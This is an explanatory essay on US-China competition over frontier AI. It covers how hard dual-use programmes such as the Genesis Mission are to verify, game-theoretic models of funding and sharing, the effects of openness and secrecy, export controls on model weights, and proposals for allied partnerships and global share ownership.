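Weapons hardware is easier to recognise, at least when it is large. But an inspector who counts armed aircraft cannot see whether their software can select targets without a human. The understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in major military operations is therefore very hard to verify. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit the uses of AI that others can observe, rather than the AI they own, but nobody can detect a violation of such a limit until the damage is done.

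### What could a foreigner verify about the Genesis Mission?

The Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's AI science programme, is harder to interpret than an ordinary company's data centre because it also includes nuclear weapons sites and national security work. An analyst in Beijing has to estimate how much of it is military and whether that share is growing.

A single experiment can serve both civilian and military purposes. At the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, scientists fire lasers at tiny capsules of fuel to make atoms fuse. This helps them study fusion as a source of energy and maintain nuclear weapons without test explosions. An AI model that learned to design better capsules could be useful for both.

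| Question | What the analyst can find out | What the analyst cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | The companies and laboratories that the department names | Any secret terms or partners |
| How much computing power is there? | The size of the buildings and their power supply, and the speeds of supercomputers that the department announces | How much computing time goes to weapons work |
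| What are the models for? | Published research and calls for proposals | Secret projects, and copies of civilian models on secret networks |
| Is the purpose changing? | Scientists who stop publishing, or new security around a building | A change that leaves the staff and buildings as they were |

Published papers can confirm that Genesis does real science, but they can't rule out substantial unpublished work of other kinds. A sudden stop in publication may be more informative. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals and inferred that the research had become secret.

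Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty, but the United States would be less willing to admit them to its weapons laboratories than to almost any other site. To find out how operators divided a supercomputer's time, inspectors might have to see records of weapons simulations. They also couldn't monitor models leaving a laboratory the way inspectors monitored missiles leaving the plant at Votkinsk, because a model can be sent out over a network.

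The department could make the programme easier to interpret by running its civilian projects on separate computers, at laboratories that do no weapons work, and publishing how much computing time each project used. Foreigners could then check more of the programme without gaining access to nuclear secrets. This would cost money and leave some machines idle while others were full, and it would not stop anyone from copying a finished model to a secret network.

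American policy has favoured combining the defence and commercial industries since the 1990s. In the National Research Council's *Dual-Use Technologies and National Security* (1997), Paul Kaminski, then a senior Pentagon official, said the department had "no choice" but to merge them into a single industrial base. Commercial research spending had overtaken the Pentagon's in 1965. A new generation of commercial technology appeared every three or four years, while a major weapon took fifteen years to develop and buy.

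His reasons were cost and speed, and they apply even more strongly to AI. But the policy, much like China's military-civil fusion, makes a country's commercial technology look to outsiders like part of its military strength.

### Does military spending help civilians?

Governments often defend military research by pointing to civilian products that came out of it, such as the internet. If military research regularly leads to such products, even a programme that begins with weapons will acquire civilian value.

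*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) measures how government research funding affects what companies spend on research themselves. It uses data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual French firms. Governments may support industries that were about to grow anyway, which could make a simple comparison misleading. Moretti and colleagues therefore predicted changes in each industry's defence research funding from the country's total defence research budget and the industry's usual share of it. If an industry usually gets a fifth of the money and the total rises by $1 billion for military reasons, its predicted increase is $200 million, whatever its commercial prospects.

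One study found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by about 5 to 6 per cent. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries. Defence research thus seems to increase private research rather than replace it. But these are averages across many industries and may not hold for frontier AI, where companies already spend enormous sums and compete for a small number of researchers.

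In AI, a government can also help companies by giving them data. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) studied 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and 28,023 government contracts to firms in this industry. A company that analyses street video for the police can train its software on that video, then use what it has learned to make a product for shops.

Beraja and colleagues looked at firms whose first government contract came from the police or another public security agency. They called a contract data-rich if the area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. They then compared how the two groups' software output changed after the contract. Because both groups had won security contracts, state money and prestige are less likely to explain the difference.

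After three years, the firms with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products (20.2 per cent of their earlier output) and 2.9 more government products (51.9 per cent) than expected from the comparison group. The two groups had followed similar trends before the contracts, which makes it more likely that the data caused the difference. One weakness is that the computer program used to sort products by intended customer was right only about 72 per cent of the time.

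These were mostly police contracts, not military ones, but the result shows why commercial success is a poor sign that a company has moved away from state work. A foreign analyst who saw only the new products for shops would have missed the even larger growth in products for the government.

Patent data are less encouraging about the civilian use of military research. *Dual use inventions* (Caviggioli, De Marco and colleagues, 2022) examined military inventions from 2002 to 2012 and counted one as dual-use if a later civilian patent cited it. The dual-use share fell over the period. Civilian citations also took longer to appear than military ones, and the first usually came from the same country as the invention. The study leaves out China's patent office and inventions that governments keep secret.

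Military inventions with a broad technological scope were more likely to find civilian uses, while weapons and ammunition were among the least likely. So the military research that benefits civilians most is probably also the hardest to distinguish from civilian research. If the benefits appear first in the country that developed the inventions, a rival also has little reason to welcome them.

### When both countries gain from a race

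Civilian benefits can change the two-country funding game. In the original version, a programme cost 2, brought a civilian benefit of 1, shifted power by 3 and created a hazard that cost each country 0.5. If the civilian benefit is *b* instead of 1, the results are:

| | B does not fund | B funds |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not fund** | 0, 0 | −3.5, *b* + 0.5 |
| **A funds** | *b* + 0.5, −3.5 | *b* − 3, *b* − 3 |

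Compared with having no programmes, having two leaves both countries better off if *b* is above 3 and worse off if it is below 3. If *b* is 4, for example, each ends up with 1.

Each programme still harms the other country's security as much as before. With *b* at 4, a country would get 4.5 if its rival stayed out, so the rival's programme lowers its payoff by 3.5. The two governments may still resent and fear each other's programmes, but neither would accept a deal to end both. If AI is as useful as its developers expect, a total ban will therefore be very hard to negotiate, unless the hazard is much larger than in this example.

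A moderate civilian benefit can do more harm than a small one. In another version of the game, a country that funds alone gains only 1 in power, though its rival still loses 3. Its overall payoff is *b* − 1.5, where *b* is the civilian benefit. Neither country wants to go first when *b* is 1, but once *b* is above 1.5, a country will start a programme for civilian reasons. If *b* is 2, both countries fund and each ends up with −1, so they harm each other by pursuing ordinary economic benefits.

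Both countries could do better if each ran a purely civilian programme. Suppose that such a programme shifts no power and creates half the hazard. If both countries keep to this, each gets *b* − 2.5, which is 0.5 more than if both programmes were military. But a country that secretly made its programme military would get *b* + 0.25, a gain of 2.75. This gain is the same whatever *b* is, so although civilian value can make a rival's programme tolerable, it doesn't reduce the rival's incentive to hide a weapon in it.

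Civilian value does give other countries something to take away. Suppose a country that is caught cheating loses its whole civilian benefit, perhaps because foreign suppliers stop selling it chips. Cheating no longer pays if

chance of being caught × *b* > 2.75

Inspections can be less reliable when the civilian uses are more valuable. If *b* is 4, the chance of being caught must be above 69 per cent, but if *b* is 10, it only needs to be above 28 per cent. Distinguishability still matters because it largely determines the chance of being caught.

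Countries that accept nuclear inspections find it easier to buy reactors and fuel. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could likewise sell AI chips more freely if it could verify how buyers used them. The threat of withholding chips would be weaker against China, which is building its own chip industry so that foreigners cannot cut it off.

High civilian value also leads companies to oppose inspection. When governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, chemical companies pressed for limits on inspectors to protect their trade secrets. AI companies have at least as much to protect, and governments depend on them for economic growth as well as for weapons.

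States agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention even though chemicals are everywhere in the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe point out that armies used chemical weapons for only a few purposes, so inspectors could learn little about the rest of a country's forces. Frontier AI as a whole lacks this advantage, but some uses of it might not. For example, a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would cost companies almost nothing and leave other military uses of AI unrestricted. It would still be hard to verify, because nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

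## Openness and secrecy: what sharing knowledge, models and ownership does to a race

A government that keeps foreign inspectors out of its weapons laboratories can still let its AI companies publish research, release models or sell shares abroad. People call all of these openness, but outsiders get something different from each:

| Kind of openness | What outsiders get | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
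| Published research | Methods and results | Everyone, including rivals and criminals |
| Open-weight models | A working model, though usually not its training data or training code | Anyone with enough chips to run it |
| Inspection | Evidence about particular promises, and perhaps some secrets | The inspectors and whoever they report to |
| Public rules | What the state demands of its labs, and who decides | Everyone |
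| Foreign membership or ownership | A share of the benefits, and perhaps votes and inside information | Member governments or shareholders |

Some forms of openness mainly help a rival catch up, while others mainly help it judge what it is facing. They also differ in how long they last. A government can expel inspectors, change its rules or seize foreigners' shares, but nobody can recall a published method or a downloaded model.

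### Why publishing everything makes a race closer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) mostly considers what would happen if developers promptly published their code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He expected the near-term effects to be good on balance, because software costs almost nothing to copy. His main concern was that more labs would be close to the front in the last stage before superintelligence, because labs with the same algorithms would differ only in computing power and data.

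A leader in a close race may be unable to pause. Bostrom imagines a lab that needs six more months to build and test its controls after the rest of its system works. The lab can take that time only if its lead is longer than six months. Safety measures that reduce performance also require a lead. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a lab that is far ahead can use it without being overtaken.

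Openness can also make AI safer. Outside researchers can find dangers that a lab's own staff missed. Bostrom thinks people deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, which they can test more directly. Developers also have less reason to hurry if they expect to share in the benefits whoever wins.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's racing model shows how these effects can conflict. In the model, safety equals the lead divided by enmity, so a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1 give safety of 0.3. If publishing everything cut the lead to 0.1 but halved enmity by spreading the benefits, safety would fall to 0.2. If foreigners instead owned shares in the leader, and this halved enmity without reducing the lead, safety would rise to 0.6.

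Bostrom favours openness about safety methods, goals and governance more than openness about code. Openness also affects whether a state takes over its labs. If labs reveal how capable their systems are, officials can see when and where to step in. If labs publish their code, a government has less to seize, and more of the work happens in other countries. A lab that wanted to avoid nationalisation would have some reason to publish its code and hide its progress, nearly the opposite of what Bostrom recommends.

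A lab could publish its work now and stop when AI becomes dangerous. This would add little risk, because early methods will probably have spread by then anyway. But if rivals know the lab may stop publishing, they cannot count on it to share the benefits later. OpenAI's founders said they wanted to prevent a few from controlling AI, yet the company later kept the weights of its strongest models secret.

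### What secrecy costs

Jay Stowsky, a scholar of technology policy, argued in the early 2000s that a country developing dual-use digital technology would usually be safer if it shared information about it. He warned that if the United States kept too much secret, its companies could lose their technological and commercial lead, leaving the country and its allies less secure. His argument is strongest when the country sharing the information is also best able to use it, and weaker when a rival can copy the technology within months.

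During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep about 11,000 inventions secret, many of them in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. The economist Daniel Gross found that the orders kept the inventions out of public view, but also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on them and made it harder for companies to sell products based on them. Secrecy may harm AI users less than this, because a lab can sell access to a model without revealing how it works. But researchers who want to improve on the model face much the same problem as wartime inventors who couldn't see the secret work.

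Enemies sometimes have good reason to share safety methods. Between 1961 and 1963, the United States shared basic methods of preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosions with the Soviet Union. More complex methods are harder to share, because scientists from both sides have to work together long enough to pass on practical skills, and they have to do so without giving away secrets. AI safety may have the same problem. A lab can easily publish a list of dangers to test for, but explaining how it found a particular weakness might reveal a lot about its model.

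### Showing compliance without revealing secrets

Inspectors of dual-use technology may learn too much, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a check that would reveal very little. An auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that does not reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. If a tenth of the chips were secretly busy and each busy chip failed the test, an auditor who checked 30 would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the test cannot find chips in a building the auditor does not know about.

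A developer also has to decide what to prove. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing capabilities can raise or lower the danger, so proving that a rival is only weeks behind may do more harm than proving nothing. Proving that a training run has passed certain tests may be safer than revealing how good the resulting model is.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader can also offer a rival knowledge in return for staying out of a race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leading state shares some discoveries and the trailing state gives up pursuing the most dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.

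In the model, two states can discover *transformative AI*, a breakthrough that ends the contest. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1. Research may produce a discovery, which could be ordinary or the breakthrough. It may also cause an accident that hurts both states. An ordinary discovery is worth twice as much to a state that has it alone as to each state when both have it.

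Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both do what they would have done without it, which usually means racing. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets new knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one is experimenting.

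Whether they agree to this depends on the gap. In one example, the winner gains 1 in every later period and the loser loses 4:

| Laggard's distance behind | Does the leader accept? | Does the laggard accept? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Yes | No, because it has a good chance of winning |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more | No, because it will probably win anyway | Yes |

Stafford and Trager call this the *Goldilocks effect*. Lower stakes can make the pact impossible, because the leader has less to fear from a race. If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, the leader will not share, whatever the gap between it and the laggard. When ordinary discoveries are worth little, however, a large enough gap can prevent a race without any sharing, because the laggard gives up.

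Paying the laggard to stop racing can fail where sharing knowledge would work. If the leader only paid money, the gap would keep growing until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader could then stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared discoveries would keep the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader cheated.

The pact does not always require reliable monitoring. A laggard may have little reason to research in secret if the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely and severe. If the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, the leader can hand over one discovery at fixed intervals. This arrangement can fail if the leader makes no new discoveries and runs out of things to share, because the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating.

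The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a historical example of offering shared knowledge in exchange for restraint. Many countries without nuclear weapons objected to a draft that required them to forgo the bomb and offered little in return. The final text promised them "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy. About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty does not fully explain this gap, because some countries rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. Some research finds that countries that received civilian nuclear help became more likely to seek the bomb.

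A pact between the United States and China would be harder to reach than the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The nuclear powers already had their weapons in 1968, whereas China would have to let the United States reach transformative AI first. If Chinese leaders expected the winner to dominate them, a supply of older discoveries would be poor compensation. General AI research also serves many purposes, so the shared discoveries might help China build what it had promised not to build. The model leaves out war and sabotage, which a desperate country that is behind in the race might prefer to a bad deal.

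### Sharing benefits and sharing power

The two-country funding game can show why sharing a programme's benefits has a different effect from sharing its power. Suppose that a share *s* of each programme's civilian benefit *b* also reaches the other country, at no cost to the funder. The results become:

| | B does not fund | B funds |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not fund** | 0, 0 | *sb* − 3.5, *b* + 0.5 |
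| **A funds** | *b* + 0.5, *sb* − 3.5 | *b*(1 + *s*) − 3 each |

If *b* is 2, two programmes leave each country with −1 when they share nothing and 1 when they share everything, so with full sharing both countries prefer two programmes to none. But sharing doesn't change either country's decision, because each still gains *b* + 0.5 by funding a programme, whatever the other does. It only reduces the harm a programme does to the rival, from 3.5 to 3.5 − *sb*.

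Sharing power can change the decision. Suppose that a share *l* of the power gain leaks to the rival, perhaps because the developer publishes the weights or spies steal them. A lone programme then shifts power by 3(1 − *l*) instead of 3, and a country's gain from funding is

*b* + 0.5 − 3*l*

With *b* at 1, this gain disappears when *l* is 0.5. If more than half the power leaks, neither country funds a programme, and each gets 0 instead of −2. In the version of the game where countries mainly fear falling behind, a leak of this size would also stop one programme from provoking another, because the rival would lose too little power by staying out to have a reason to follow.

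If *b*, the value to civilians, is above 2.5, both countries fund a programme even if all the power leaks. Frontier AI may well be this valuable, in which case openness would make a rival's programme easier to tolerate but would not prevent it.

Most seriously, the game omits the risk that people outside the two governments will misuse what the governments share. Suppose each open programme helps criminals or terrorists do harm *m* to each country. Sharing civilian benefits is then worthwhile only if *sb* is greater than 2*m*. The harm could be very large if attacking is much cheaper than defending, which Bostrom fears may become true of engineered microbes. If 100 groups could each make a deadly microbe, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of releasing it, the chance of at least one release would be about 63 per cent.

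The game also does not account for competitors rushing. A leak that discourages a country from starting a programme could make an existing race more dangerous by bringing the competitors closer together. And companies that expect others to copy their discoveries may spend less on research, which would reduce *b*.

### Chinese open-weight models and the American response

Chinese labs that publish their models' weights share both benefits and power. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), this openness has won them trust and users around the world but cost them revenue. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, describes DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai as important suppliers whose users include businesses in India.

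US officials remain wary of the models. The USCC wants security reviews before anyone uses them in sensitive work, and the Commerce Department barred them from its AI export programme. In July 2026, senior US officials said they would investigate Chinese companies for allegedly distilling American models and might sanction them for stealing intellectual property. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied that the United States was politicising trade and technology and smearing Chinese companies on groundless pretexts.

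Published weights let American officials test what a Chinese model can do, which should make them worry less about a secret breakthrough. But the weights do not reveal the training data, the developer's next project or every hidden flaw. Openly released Chinese models also take customers from American companies. Publishing weights can therefore weaken one reason for an arms race while intensifying commercial competition.

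In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of AI models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that the rule exempted published weights, as well as any closed model less powerful than the best published one. A Chinese lab could therefore have loosened the controls by publishing a model more powerful than any already published. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

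Closed models give a government much more power over foreign users. According to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's city government, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two AI models in June 2026. A later issue of the bulletin reported that by early July the department had withdrawn an export-control order on Anthropic's main models. This was probably part of the same episode as the restriction on Fable 5. A foreign company that had built its business on those models could have suddenly lost access, but one that had downloaded a Chinese model could have kept using it.

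### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on their own country's models. Their draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export freely. Companies would need a licence to export a large model's weights, unpublished source code or design if the model met any one of three tests. ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, describes how Chinese models measured up that month:

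| Test | Chinese models that met it |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations in training | None released. The largest had used about a fifth of that. |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max |
| Among the world's top ten on performance, use, safety, training efficiency or another measure | Unclear, because the draft names no official ranking |

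The second test covers models that the first would miss. Many Chinese labs save computing power with a design called *mixture of experts*, which uses only a small part of the model for each piece of text. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters in use times the number of pieces of text. One of the four models has 2.4 trillion parameters but, judging by its name, uses only about 95 billion at a time. If it trained on 20 trillion pieces of text, it would need about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. If it used all its parameters, it would need about 2.9 × 10^26, well over the limit.

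The draft exempts technology that is already public through open weights or academic papers. It is less clear how it treats the first release of a new model. Global Times, a state newspaper, quotes the commerce ministry as promising automatic licences for open-source development, so companies could go ahead once they had registered. This would let Chinese labs keep publishing but give officials notice of each release, and perhaps an easy way to tighten the rules later. ChinaTalk points out that labs have a reason to release their largest models before the rules become final.

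Foreigners could still use covered models through apps and websites. However, The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that putting a covered model on a server abroad would count as an export. A Chinese company using its own foreign servers might get an automatic licence. The rules could therefore encourage labs to sell online access instead of publishing weights. Beijing could later cut off that access, just as Washington can with American models.

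The ministry says the controls are meant to prevent misuse, for example by criminals who use AI to write malicious code, and are not aimed at any country. ChinaTalk notes that the same list has recently covered technologies that give China leverage over other countries, such as methods of processing rare earths. Both motives are plausible. If the controls lead labs to stop publishing their best models, terrorists will find it harder to get them, but American officials will also find it harder to measure Chinese progress and may rely more on guesses.

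The draft is an example of openness about rules. Foreigners could read its thresholds and send comments until 15 November, whereas the US government has kept its framework for reviewing frontier models private.

### An American partnership with allies

Belfield proposes that the United States develop frontier AI in a partnership with its allies and private companies. Members might include Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They would start by building one large data centre and training one model, then pay for a bigger project if the first went well. In time, the partnership might get first or exclusive access to the most advanced chips. Private labs would then have to join to stay at the frontier.

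Belfield compares this partnership with a private project and a purely American national project. He ranks the partnership first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and preventing misuse, second to the national project for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgements, and they depend partly on how much influence the allies would actually have. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions after notifying or consulting the others.

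China might worry less about a surprise attack from the partnership than from an American project, because Washington could not easily plan one without its allies noticing. The partnership would also have to tell its members when each training run would start, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use. It could give China an edited version of this information, along with the results of safety tests. Because the project would grow in steps, it would be hard to keep a data centre of similar size secret.

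But China would not be a member, because Belfield considers the risk of spying and theft too high. The partnership would also tighten the restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Belfield accepts that China could feel threatened. That seems likely, since one purpose of the plan is to give the United States and its allies a clear lead. Beijing would learn from advance notice of a training run that the lead was about to grow, but would get no share of the benefits.

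The allies could restrain Washington by threatening to leave the project. The Netherlands and Taiwan have companies vital to making advanced chips, and Belfield thinks the allies could try to build a rival project with Canadian energy and British researchers. But the Asian allies depend on American forces for protection against China, so the threat might not be credible. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust a restraint that might disappear in a crisis over Taiwan.

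### Selling shares to rivals

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies build AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world, including rivals such as China. As an example, he suggests a cap of 20 per cent for any one country. The government where a company is based would still regulate its safety but would promise not to nationalise it.

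Bostrom suggests ways to make this promise more credible. The company could put some of its data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the company's host government broke its word. Foreign governments could also hold digital keys. For example, nine countries might each send regular signed messages to the data centres, which would shut down if fewer than four arrived. At least six countries would therefore have to withhold their messages to stop the company.

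A 20 per cent stake could bring far less than 20 per cent of the votes. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. Suppose a company has a billion ordinary shares, and its founders hold ten million shares with 1,000 votes each. A country that owned a fifth of the ordinary shares would have 200 million of the 11 billion votes, or less than 2 per cent. It would get nearly a fifth of the profits but have almost no say over whether the company helped the US military.

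In the funding game, this means sharing benefits without sharing power. If *b* is 10 and a fifth of it reaches the rival, a programme's harm to the rival falls from 3.5 to 1.5, but the shift in power is as large as before. Bostrom accepts that China would therefore probably still build its own AI, since the United States might refuse to export the best systems. He cites Intelsat, an international satellite network in which members owned shares. The Soviet Union and its allies built a rival network, Intersputnik. He argues only that shares in the leading company might make a rival's effort less urgent, or help persuade it to step back if racing became obviously suicidal.

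Chinese leaders might also doubt that they could keep their shares. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank reserves. China could expect similar treatment in a war over Taiwan, when it would most want a say over American AI. Political and business leaders with money in the company might oppose a seizure, as Bostrom hopes, but Western companies with large investments in Russia did not prevent the freeze.

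The United States and China already restrict foreign ownership of sensitive technology. The US government can block foreign investors from taking control of a company and can limit their voting rights. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, but the deal was reversed after a Chinese security review. China's October draft would also require a licence before covered technology could pass into foreign control.

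Chinese leaders would probably feel less excluded by Bostrom's plan than by Belfield's, because they could share in the profits, but Belfield's would tell them more about what the Americans were doing. A combined plan could let Chinese investors own shares in an American lab and give Beijing notice of the lab's training runs and edited results from its safety tests. The United States could do this without giving China any model weights, though it would have to let China profit from AI while trying to keep AI chips from it.
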